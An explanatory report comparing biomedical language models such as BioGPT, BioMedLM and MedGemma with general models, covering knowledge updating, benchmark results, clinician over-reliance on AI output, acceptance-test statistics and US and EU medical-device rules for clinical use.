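BioGPT and BioMedLM can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time, including the question, the sources and the answer. If the question and answer take 200 tokens, 824 remain for sources. A typical PubMed abstract has about 240 words, or perhaps 330 tokens, so only two would fit. Kim and colleagues' 16 passages would not fit. GPT-4o, by comparison, accepts 128,000 tokens.

With so little space for retrieved text, the search has to rank the right passage at or near the top. In Kim and colleagues' study, the top passage was irrelevant for 63% of patients' questions and 82% of exam-style ones. BioMedLM's PubMedQA score shows that a fine-tuned version can use a relevant abstract, but that test supplies the abstract, so the result didn't depend on a search.

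Database sentences use the space better, since more than 50 would fit at about 15 tokens each. In the federated retrieval study, the program could discard 90% of the retrieved sentences and keep most of the gains on questions about which substance in the body a drug affects. On the questions about drugs and processes, discarding more than 40% removed the small benefit.

BioMistral has a somewhat longer limit of about 4,000 tokens, but *Med-HEAL* reports that long hospital discharge notes can use up most of it. BioMistral also tended to ignore instructions to look for errors and to write unrelated biomedical facts instead.

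### The three remedies on the same facts

In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) compared all three remedies on 283 findings from cancer trials published since 2025. Each finding states whether one treatment is better than, worse than or no different from another. They added the findings in 48 weekly batches to five models, two of them medical, with 4 or 8 billion parameters each. The table shows the average change in score, in percentage points, for the best fine-tuning method and some of the others.

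| Method | Same question | Reworded | Treatments swapped | Open request for advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (SEEKR) | +64.3 | +50.9 | +27.5 | −0.4 |
| Editing weights (MEMIT) | +20.8 | +11.6 | −5.2 | −18.5 |
| Editing the prompt (IKE) | +50.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Retrieval by word search (BM25) | +11.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Correct abstract supplied | +27.6 | +19.0 | +23.4 | +39.8 |

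Fine-tuning carried over best to new wordings. This table shows how well the models learned new facts, whereas Gekhman and colleagues looked mainly at the damage to old ones, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the warnings about teaching new facts this way. SEEKR also replays earlier examples during training to reduce forgetting, but its gain still averaged 51 points on the newest batch and only 30 on earlier ones.

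None of the fine-tuning or editing methods helped when the question asked for treatment advice without naming the two treatments. Giving the model the correct abstract did help, but keyword search never found it because these questions named only the disease and the clinical setting. For BioGPT and BioMedLM, the search therefore matters at least as much as the model.

The side effects varied between models. Fine-tuning with SEEKR lowered one Llama 3-based medical model's score on unrelated cancer questions by 21 points, and two other fine-tuning methods lowered it by 30 and 31. The scores of the other four models, including Google's MedGemma, changed by less than 2 points. Thede and colleagues also found that answering questions usually takes more computation in the long run than updating the model. Editing methods that add a separate memory to the model took roughly 100 to 500 seconds per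 test case, while most others took 2 to 10.

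## Choosing between a specialised and a general model

A team can replace BioGPT or BioMedLM instead of repairing it, but must then decide whether the new model needs medical training.

Supporters of specialised models say that they perform better than general models of the same size (as BioMedLM did against GPT-Neo), have training text that anyone can inspect, can run privately on a hospital's own computers, and cost little. Only the first advantage depends on specialisation. An open general model of the same size can run on the same computers at about the same cost. Outsiders can inspect training text only if the makers publish it, and the makers of OpenBioLLM, a medical version of Meta's Llama 3, have not published theirs.

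Google Research's *MedGemma* presents low running cost as an advantage of the company's 27-billion-parameter medical model. The model came within 3 points of DeepSeek R1, a leading open general model, on MedQA at about a tenth of the running cost. But Gemma 3, the general model of the same size that Google built it from, should cost about the same to run.

### Why a model's own base is the fairer comparison

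Most medical models now start as general ones. Comparing a medical model with its base, the general model it was trained from, isolates the effect of the medical training, whereas the results of a comparison with an older or smaller model also reflect other differences between the two.

Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models*, provide the numbers for an example. On 140 clinical cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, OpenBioLLM-70B scored 66.4% and Llama 2 70B scored 45.7%, so medical training might seem to have added almost 21 points. But OpenBioLLM-70B comes from Llama 3 70B, which scored 65.0% by itself:

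$$66.4-45.7=\underbrace{(65.0-45.7)}_{\text{newer general model}}+\underbrace{(66.4-65.0)}_{\text{medical training}}=19.3+1.4$$

The 1.4 points amount to two cases.

BioGPT and BioMedLM were trained from scratch, so there is no base model to compare them with. The nearest equivalent is the comparison between BioMedLM and GPT-Neo, but those models also differ in vocabulary and in how many times they were trained on the PubMed text.

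Comparing a medical model with its base model shows whether the medical training helped, but not which model to use. A hospital that can run a 70-billion-parameter general model gains little from a 7-billion-parameter medical model that outperforms only its weak base model.

### Ten medical models against their bases

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compares seven medical language models with the general models they were adapted from. An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), covers ten models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It uses 13 sets of questions on medical knowledge, including MedQA and PubMedQA, and 8 sets on patients' notes.

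Small changes in a prompt's layout can shift a model's score, so the researchers tuned the prompt separately for each model. They usually tried 11 layouts with 10 sets of worked examples and kept whichever of the 110 combinations did best on separate questions. They then calculated the medical model's lead over its base:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(m_i-b_i)$$

Here *N* is the number of test questions, *m<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the medical model gets question *i* right and 0 if it doesn't, and *b<sub>i</sub>* is the same for the base model. To allow for chance, they redrew the questions at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats within each draw, and recalculated the lead each time. The medical model won if the middle 95% of the results was all above zero and lost if it was all below.

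| Questions | Set-up | Comparisons | Medical model won | Tie | Medical model lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | Three worked examples | 89 | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge | Three worked examples, answer restricted to a letter | 89 | 11.2% | 74.2% | 14.6% |
| Medical knowledge | Both models fine-tuned | 26 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Patients' notes | Three worked examples | 30 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
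| Patients' notes | Both models fine-tuned | 75 | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

The first row makes medical training look worse than it is. Of the 34 losses, 22 belong to Meditron-7B and BioMedGPT-LM-7B, two models derived from Llama 2 7B. When the program allowed only the option letters as answers, total losses fell to 13, so many of the losses came from wrongly formatted answers rather than missing knowledge. But the number of wins didn't rise.

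The ties don't prove that the models were equally good either. Nine of the 13 knowledge tests are MMLU subjects, and some have only about 100 questions, so few that even a lead of several points can be chance.

Fine-tuning is the test condition closest to how people use BioGPT and BioMedLM. In this condition, medical training improved scores on exam-style knowledge by an average of only 1.6 points and made almost no difference on patients' notes. Medical versions of Llama 3 also outperformed their general counterparts less often than most of those based on the older Llama 2.

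Jeong and colleagues could reproduce the more favourable results in earlier papers. When they tuned the prompt only for the medical model, gave no worked examples and counted any lead as a win, the medical models won 74.2% of the knowledge comparisons. When they tuned prompts separately for each model and tested whether leads could be due to chance, the medical models won 9.0%. With separate prompts, Clinical-Camel-70B won no comparisons and lost 36.4%. When both models used the prompt that worked best for Clinical-Camel-70B, it won 54.5% and lost none. On one test, the best prompt formats for the two models differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

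The most likely explanation for such small gains is that the general models had already trained on much of the same text. Dorfner and colleagues note that Llama 3's training text contained 15 trillion tokens. BioMedLM's training text was about 0.2% of that size.

### Clinical cases and missing information

These knowledge tests had all been public for years, so Dorfner and colleagues looked for material that the makers of medical models were unlikely to have used in fine-tuning. They took multiple-choice cases from two journals, the 140 from *JAMA* and 347 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*). The table shows the medical model's score first and the general model's second.

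| Medical model | General model | *JAMA* cases | *NEJM* cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 70B | 66.4% / 65.0% | 74.1% / 74.6% |
| Med42-70B | Llama 2 70B | 52.9% / 45.7% | 56.5% / 43.5% |
| JSL-MedMNX-7B | Mistral 7B | 53.6% / 52.1% | 46.7% / 46.4% |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B | 27.9% / 52.1% | 37.2% / 46.4% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 8B | 17.9% / 57.1% | 30.0% / 64.3% |
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 7B | 12.9% / 44.3% | 4.9% / 26.8% |

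Med42 is the clearest success for medical training. Its developers trained it on exam questions and conversational data as well as papers. By contrast, Meditron-7B scored 4.9%. Random choice would score higher even with ten options per question, so the model was mostly failing to give a usable answer.

Two of the large gaps also come from comparing a medical model with a model other than the one it was built from. According to Jeong and colleagues, BioMistral was built from version 0.1 of Mistral's chat model, but Dorfner and colleagues compared it with version 0.2. OpenBioLLM-8B was built from the plain Llama 3 8B but was compared with the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions. In Jeong and colleagues' study, which compared BioMistral with its actual base, it was the only medical model to win more knowledge comparisons than it lost both with and without worked examples.

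The general models may also have seen the cases in training, since the cases had been on the web. Dorfner and colleagues reply that a medical model inherits whatever its base model learned. This holds for OpenBioLLM-70B but is less certain for BioMistral, which was compared with a later release.

One useful result for judging factual reliability comes from LongHealth, a test that uses long, fictional patient records. In one part, the model has to recognise that the record doesn't contain the requested information. Llama 3 70B scored 91.7% and OpenBioLLM-70B only 62.9%, although the two were level on the clinical cases. In another test, on assigning diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, about 94% of Llama 3 70B's codes were valid, compared with 74% of OpenBioLLM-70B's. Medical training seems to have left OpenBioLLM-70B's exam-style knowledge intact while making it more likely to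 invent an answer. This doesn't always happen. JSL-MedMNX, another medical model, did better than Mistral 7B at recognising missing information.

### Replies from the makers of medical models

One reply is that multiple-choice questions are the wrong test. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* reports an expert comparison of answers from GPT-4o and the paper's own 8-billion-parameter medical model. When the task was extracting information from clinical text, the reviewers preferred the medical model on factual accuracy in 35% of cases and GPT-4o in 24%, and were neutral in 33%. The paper reports a larger lead for the medical model on biomedical questions.

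Jeong and colleagues concede that their findings may not extend to other tasks, since they tested only questions with fixed answers. But the CLEVER result is weak evidence about recall, because the models were usually given the source text. It also records which answer was preferred, which doesn't show how many errors either answer contained.

Another reply is that better training can avoid the damage. *BioMamba* trained general models further on biomedical text, which improved their predictions of PubMed abstracts and left their predictions of ordinary web text largely unchanged. This is evidence that forgetting is not inevitable, but the models got better at predicting what researchers write, which may be false.

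Google's MedGemma provides the most substantial evidence for choosing a specialised model, because Google compared it with Gemma 3, the general model it is based on. The Decoder's *Google unveils MedGemma an open source AI model suite for medical applications* reports that the 4-billion-parameter version scored 64.4% on MedQA, against 50.7% for Gemma 3, and the 27-billion-parameter version scored 87.7%, against 74.9%. Gaps of about 13 points are far too large to be chance on a test of this size. Google also trained MedGemma on patient records, which most of the models in Jeong and colleagues' study lacked. But the training material included medical questions with answers, so some of the gain may come from practice with exam-style questions.

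### MedGemma 2 and its rivals in late 2026

Few developers now build medical models the way Microsoft built BioGPT and Stanford built BioMedLM. According to *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026), developers usually take a general model, continue training it on medical text and then fine-tune it on instructions or particular tasks. The paper's examples include Me-LLaMA, which is based on Llama, and Hulu-Med, which also handles medical images and video.

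The newest is MedGemma 2, which Mohta and Golden (2026) announced in *Introducing MedGemma 2* on 3 December. Google built it from Gemma 4 in two sizes. The larger has about 26 billion parameters but uses about 4 billion for each token, and the smaller, E4B, runs on phones and laptops. Both accept 128,000 tokens, 125 times as many as BioMedLM. They can also write queries to fetch a patient's records and cite passages from documents that a developer supplies.

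The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, in 自由時報's *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2* (2026), reports results for both sizes and for the matching versions of Gemma 4:

| Test | Size | MedGemma 2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench (finding records, calculating and placing orders) | 26B | 86.3% | 81.3% |
| | E4B | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified (calculations with clinical formulas) | 26B | 72.8% | 66.2% |
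| | E4B | 59.1% | 37.9% |

Medical training helped in every comparison, and it helped most with the small model's calculations. But the small MedGemma 2 still did worse on both tests than the large Gemma 4. A hospital with enough memory to run the larger model would gain more from it than from the medical version of the smaller one.

Neither test measures how well a model recalls facts about diseases and treatments. Google also tested how accurately the models answer from supplied papers and guidelines. Both scored above 94%, but this test also measures reading, not recall. Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026) reports that the small model scored 82.3% on the MedQA exam, against 69.1% for its predecessor. The base model also changed, so the 13-point gain can't be attributed to medical training.

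Large general models lead in the 2026 tests described in earlier sections, which are the best recent evidence on recall. GPT-5 beat MedGemma 27B by 17 points on guidelines that had changed. The best general model scored more than twice as high as any biomedical one on drugs for mental disorders, and also on the rarest diseases. Most of these general models are far larger than the biomedical ones, so the gaps don't show that medical training is useless.

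In Mo and colleagues' test of drug names, the medical model Meditron3 did no better than the Qwen2.5 model it was built on. As of 5 December 2026, nobody had published such a test for MedGemma 2, released two days earlier.

### Who still uses BioGPT and BioMedLM

MedGemma has largely replaced BioGPT and BioMedLM as an open model for developers. Google counts more than 10 million downloads of the MedGemma family since 2025, which is over 400,000 a month even if spread over two full years. BioGPT-Large had 2,331 monthly downloads in mid-2026.

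Researchers still study the two older models. In 2025, Yi and colleagues edited facts in them, and Shang and colleagues included them in their genetics test. Other papers mention them as history. *Reflection- and Curriculum-Based Instruction Tuning for Diabetes-Specialized Large Language Models*, from August 2026, lists BioGPT and BioBERT among earlier models that improved results on biomedical benchmarks.

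BioMedLM still has one advantage over its successors because anyone can search all the text it was trained on before fine-tuning. A model built on Gemma or Llama retains what its base learned from text that the public can't fully inspect. If MedGemma 2 repeats a retracted claim, a researcher can't tell whether the claim came from Google's medical text, the general text or both.

Small specialised models have held up best at extraction, but the successful ones analyse text and don't generate it. *Evaluation of large language model performance* (Feng, Ronzano and colleagues, May 2024) compared GPT-4 with published results for PubMedBERT on 13 biomedical datasets. GPT-4 trailed PubMedBERT by 25 to 41 points on classifying relations and by 16 to 32 on finding names. MedLLaMA-13B, a medical model that generates text, did worse than the general models on most tasks.

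PubMedBERT had been fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-4 received at most three in its prompt, so the result is as much evidence for fine-tuning as for training on biomedical text. GPT-4 is also several generations old. But the result fits the RareDis test, in which a pipeline based on PubMedBERT beat BioMedLM, a model with eight times as many parameters. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* also describes a fine-tuned clinical model that outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on patient records.

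### Matching the model to the need

For work with patient data, privacy depends on where the model runs, so an open general model can be as private as a medical one. The larger MedGemma 2 model needs about 58 GB of memory. A compressed version of the smaller one needs only 4 to 5 GB, but Google has published no accuracy scores for it (Faisal, 2026, *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*). MedGemma 2 also comes with Google's own terms and a list of prohibited uses, while the general model Gemma 4 has the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

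| Need | Where to start | Reason | What to test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about diseases and drugs | A leading general model, with retrieval from drug labels and guidelines | Large general models lead on recent recall tests | Contraindications, rare diseases and advice that has changed |
| Extracting relations from many documents | A small text-analysis model such as PubMedBERT, fine-tuned on labelled examples, or a general model if there are no examples | Fine-tuned small models are accurate and cheap to run | A few hundred documents marked by hand, with a current general model for comparison |
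| Working offline with patient data | MedGemma 2 and Gemma 4, in the largest size the hardware allows | Both run locally, and MedGemma 2 did better on records and calculations | Both models on the hospital's own tasks, in the exact version it will install |
| Studying how training text shapes answers | BioMedLM, or OLMo for a general model | Researchers can search the training text of both | How often the training text states the fact, and how often it contradicts it |

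## Deciding whether a model may be used in a clinical setting

A hospital that wants to use a language model should first find out what its makers intended it for. Microsoft released BioGPT and Stanford University released BioMedLM for research, and neither presented its model as ready for use with patients. Of the two licences, only Stanford's forbids using the model to give medical advice.

### Intended use and licences

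Microsoft's clearest statement of BioGPT's purpose came in 2023, when it told Futurism that the model was a tool to help researchers keep up with new papers. BioGPT does not check its own facts or give detailed sources, but Hoifung Poon added that his team was working on models that do both.

Microsoft's model card for BioGPT-Large contains instructions for running the model, the paper's abstract and a citation, but nothing about intended use or limitations. Microsoft's cloud catalogue nevertheless refers readers to that card for the model's limitations and biases. Luo and colleagues released BioGPT under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it. A company could build a symptom checker on BioGPT without breaching the licence, although medical-device law might still prohibit it.

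Stanford CRFM is much stricter about BioMedLM. In the model card, it advises against using the model directly for "work that may directly impact people", and the licence forbids using it to provide medical advice or interpret medical results. BigScience (2022), a research collaboration, wrote that licence for its language model, BLOOM. The ban covers derivatives, including fine-tuned versions and models trained on the original's output. Anyone who distributes the model must impose the same ban on recipients, and anyone who publishes text it generates must state that a machine wrote it.

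The licence defines "the Model" as BLOOM, so a lawyer might question how well it applies to BioMedLM. But Stanford CRFM repeats the ban in the BioMedLM model card and invites users to get in touch if their project would violate the ban's wording but not its intent. A hospital with such a project should get written permission.

Bolton and colleagues wrote in the BioMedLM paper that the model could become part of an application that answers patients' questions. But such an application would apparently breach the licence if it gave medical advice, however good its safeguards were.

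Google's *MedLM model card*, for an earlier commercial medical model, is a better example of an intended-use statement. It limits use to experts in healthcare or the life sciences, prohibits direct use by patients and use as a medical device, and calls for a person to review every draft. A hospital can check its plan against each condition, but meeting them all would not show that the model is accurate enough for the task.

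### Sorting uses by the harm an error can do

The same false statement does more harm when fewer people check it before it affects a patient.

| Use | Error that matters most | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Literature search, with a person who reads the papers | The model ranks an important paper too low | Run it on a topic for which a librarian already has a complete list |
| Extraction, with review | The model adds a false side effect or misses a true one | Compare each entry with its source sentence, and read a sample of documents in full |
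| Drafting for a clinician | The draft contains a fluent false statement, such as a wrong dose | Compare every drug, dose and diagnosis with the patient's record and the drug label |
| Advice to a patient | The answer is false, or leaves out a warning to seek urgent care | Test before release, because no clinician sees the answer first |

In the first two uses, false output is easier to catch than missing output. A researcher can discard an irrelevant paper within a few minutes but may not know that a key trial is missing from the results. A reviewer who checks only BioGPT's list of side effects can delete the false entries but can't see which true ones are missing. In the test on chemicals that cause diseases, BioGPT missed more than half of the true relationships.

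An error in a draft can also carry over into later documents. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested what happens when AI-written notes enter a patient's record and another model later summarises the record. The summaries repeated cautiously worded diagnoses that nothing in the record supported, and standard quality measures did not detect them. A clinician who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries agreed with the study's automatic grader on 22. The records date from before hospitals used language models and the AI-written notes were synthetic, so the study can't show how often this happens in practice. The findings are still a good reason to check a possible diagnosis in a draft as carefully as a definite one.

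The time spent checking a model's drafts may cancel the benefit of having them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, and warns that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. A hospital should time the whole task, including the checks. If drafts save time only when clinicians skip the checks, the hospital shouldn't use them.

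Advice to patients carries the most risk because patients usually can't recognise an error. Sha and colleagues point out that common test scores often don't reflect the danger of false reassurance and omissions. For example, a patient with chest pain may stay at home after reading a paragraph about heartburn that is correct but doesn't mention heart attacks.

### Errors that get past the reviewer

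Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes 1,000 answers, that 5% contain an error, and that reviewers catch 80% of the errors. The number that get through is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times (1-0.80) = 10$$

The 80% is the hardest of these figures to justify, because it depends on what kinds of errors the model makes. If 30 of the 50 errors are blatant and reviewers catch 95% of them, while the other 20 are subtle and reviewers catch 40%, then 1.5 blatant errors and 12 subtle ones reach users. A model that made the same 20 subtle errors but no blatant ones would cut the total from 50 to 20, but the number reaching users would fall only from 13.5 to 12.

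Clinicians and models may also err on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) contrasts their typical errors: clinicians err more when exhausted and give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently, while models invent content and change their answers when the same information comes in a different order. Reviewers would catch more errors if clinicians and models rarely erred on the same cases. But a model trained on text by doctors may have learned the habits of thought that mislead them, so the paper recommends testing clinicians and models on the same cases at each site.

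Experiments give little support for assuming that clinicians will catch most of a model's errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 exam-style questions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a retrieval system built on Meta's Llama 4. After judging whether each source CORA cited supported its answer, they could change their own.

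The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones. The table breaks down the cases in which the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| Situation | Good outcome | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Physician adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
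| Physician right, CORA wrong | Physician kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer about two-thirds of the time. This estimate is based on only 23 decisions, and its 95% interval runs from 47% to 83%. The cause could also run the other way, because physicians already persuaded by the wrong answer might be more willing to see support for it in the source. The study also had no group that reconsidered the questions without CORA, so a second look may explain part of the overall gain.

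Citations are useful evidence and should not be removed. CORA answered 93% of questions correctly when most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting source, and 66% when they did not. But a reviewer has to check whether the cited passage answers the question about the particular patient, which is harder with BioGPT because it invents references.

Training clinicians to use AI may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, and about 70% did. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for one group, and that group did significantly worse.

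Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by a model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These results don't transfer directly to BioMedLM's drafts, because reading images differs from reading text and a tool that was wrong on 30% of cases would probably lose its users' trust in practice.

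Explanations don't reliably keep a model's wrong answers from misleading clinicians. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, even when the program displayed a visual explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a program more when its answer is harder to verify. If that holds for drug facts, review will be weakest for rare diseases and unusual interactions, where models also make more errors.

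A hospital can measure its catch rate in a trial run by planting errors in drafts that clinicians review before any drafts reach patients. The planted errors should be ones the model actually makes. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, the 95% interval for their catch rate is about 67% to 89%. In the first example, this means that between 6 and 17 errors would get through, rather than exactly ten.

### How many correct answers are enough

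An acceptance test needs enough questions to rule out an unacceptable error rate. If a model's true error rate is 1%, the chance that *n* randomly drawn answers are all correct is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, this chance has to be 5% or less:

$$0.99^{n}\le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 299$$

As a rule of thumb, answering *n* questions without an error shows that a model's error rate is below 3/*n*, so showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 answers, all correct. For errors that could kill, such as recommending a daily dose of methotrexate, 1% is far too high, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

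A good model can easily fail this test. One with a true error rate of 0.5% would answer all 300 questions without an error only 22% of the time. A team can allow for this by choosing a larger test in advance. At most one error in 473 answers, or at most two in 628, would support the same conclusion. Starting with 300 questions and adding more after an error would give the model extra chances to pass, so the 95% figure would no longer hold.

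Rejecting a poor model takes far fewer questions than approving a good one. If half of a model's answers contain an error, the chance that its first five are all correct is about 3%. Physicians' ratings of BioMedLM's answers to patients implied roughly one medical error per answer, so the version they rated would almost certainly fail within a few questions.

These calculations assume that the test questions are a random sample of what users will ask. Exam questions aren't, and ten wordings of one question don't count as ten independent tests. The calculations also assume that the expert marking the answers catches every error. If the expert catches only 80% of errors, 300 answers all marked correct imply a true error rate below about 1.25%.

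Rare diseases and drug interactions need their own samples because a low average can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose 95% of questions concern common matters, on which the model is wrong 0.2% of the time, and 5% concern rare diseases, on which it is wrong 15% of the time. Its overall error rate is

$$0.95\times0.2\%+0.05\times15\%=0.94\%$$

The model meets the 1% limit even though about one in seven of its answers on rare diseases is wrong. A random sample of 300 questions would include only about 15 on rare diseases. Even if the model got all 15 right, its error rate on rare diseases could be as high as 18%. To show a rate below 1% for rare diseases, the team needs about 300 questions on them, and another 300 on interactions. If it can't find enough questions or experts for one of these groups, it should block the model from answering questions in that group.

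### Chatbots that answer patients directly

The best-known test of general chatbots on patients' questions is an audit in *BMJ Open*, which BMJ Group announced in April 2026. Researchers put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok. Two experts in each field rated the 250 answers, counting an answer as problematic if someone who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly come to harm or choose an ineffective treatment. Neither BioGPT nor BioMedLM has a published test of this size on patients' questions.

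CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that experts rated about half of the chatbots' answers as problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% (49 answers) highly. Of those 49 answers, 40 were to open-ended questions. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. They declined to answer only twice, and none of them gave a fully accurate list of references.

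The 50% figure is more useful as a stress-test result than as the error rate of a chatbot in ordinary use in late 2026, which it is not. The researchers ran the test in February 2025, on models that have since been replaced, and wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. They acknowledge that such questions may have overstated the problem. The contrast between question types still matters for any acceptance test, because a team that asks only questions with one right answer is likely to miss many of the worst errors.

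Another study, by Draelos and colleagues, used questions in which patients sought medical advice. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites its results for four chatbots from earlier generations, whose answers were problematic in 22% to 43% of cases and unsafe in 5% to 13%. Without a reviewer, even the 5% rate would let 50 unsafe answers in every 1,000 reach patients.

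Newer chatbots make fewer errors, at least on narrow topics. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a study from November 2026, tested four of them with 11 questions each about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Microsoft's Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no errors, but with only 11 answers from each, their true error rates could still be as high as about 24%. None of the 44 answers met the study's criterion for potentially harmful advice.

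The references that models give remain unreliable. In the rosacea study, the share of invented references ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Given how physicians reacted to citations in Chanda and colleagues' experiment, a patient-facing tool should show a reference only after a program has confirmed it exists and a tester has found that such references usually support the answers.

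### US and EU rules

Regulators look at the product and its intended purpose, so a program that uses a model to recommend treatments may be a medical device even if the model alone is not. The table gives the likely regulatory status of four uses, but a hospital would need legal advice on its own case.

| Use | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Literature search for researchers | Not a medical device | Not a medical device |
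| Extraction for a research database | Not a medical device | Not a medical device |
| Treatment suggestions to a clinician | Exempt if it meets four conditions | Medical device, usually class IIa or higher |
| Treatment advice to a patient | Outside that exemption | Medical device, usually class IIa or higher |

In the US, Congress exempted some decision-support software from medical-device law in 2016. To qualify, the software must work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. The FDA explains these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support, which it revised in January 2026. The revised guidance is more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when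 only one is clinically appropriate.

A tool that relied on BioMedLM's recall would have trouble meeting the last condition, because the model has no source to show for what it writes. A tool that retrieves drug labels and guidelines is more likely to meet it. However, Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that giving physicians a source doesn't ensure that they review it well.

EU law has no matching exemption for software whose output a professional can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating patients. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body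 must assess devices in all three classes.

A hospital that uses BioMedLM to build its own tool for treatment advice could count as the manufacturer. The regulation has lighter rules for devices that a hospital makes and uses itself, but only if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. A hospital would find it hard to argue this for a 2022 model when newer medical products are available.

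The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body. The maker must then manage risks, document the training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The maker must also help those people stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start of these duties for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. A hospital should check which date is in force before it signs a contract.

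### Acceptance checklist

1. Write down who will use the model, for what task, and who acts on the output. Stop if the licence or the maker's stated purpose rules this out.
2. Ask a regulatory specialist whether the finished tool is a medical device, and keep the answer in writing.
3. Name the worst plausible error and set the highest acceptable rate for it before testing.
4. Draw test questions at random from real requests, with separate samples for rare diseases, interactions, contraindications and doses.
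5. Test the exact version, prompt and document collection that staff will use, and have experts mark the answers for both errors and omissions.
6. Set any confidence threshold on one set of questions and confirm it on another.
7. Plant realistic errors in drafts, measure how many reviewers catch, and calculate how many would get through.
8. Give one person the authority to switch the tool off, log errors after launch, and repeat the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the medical advice changes.
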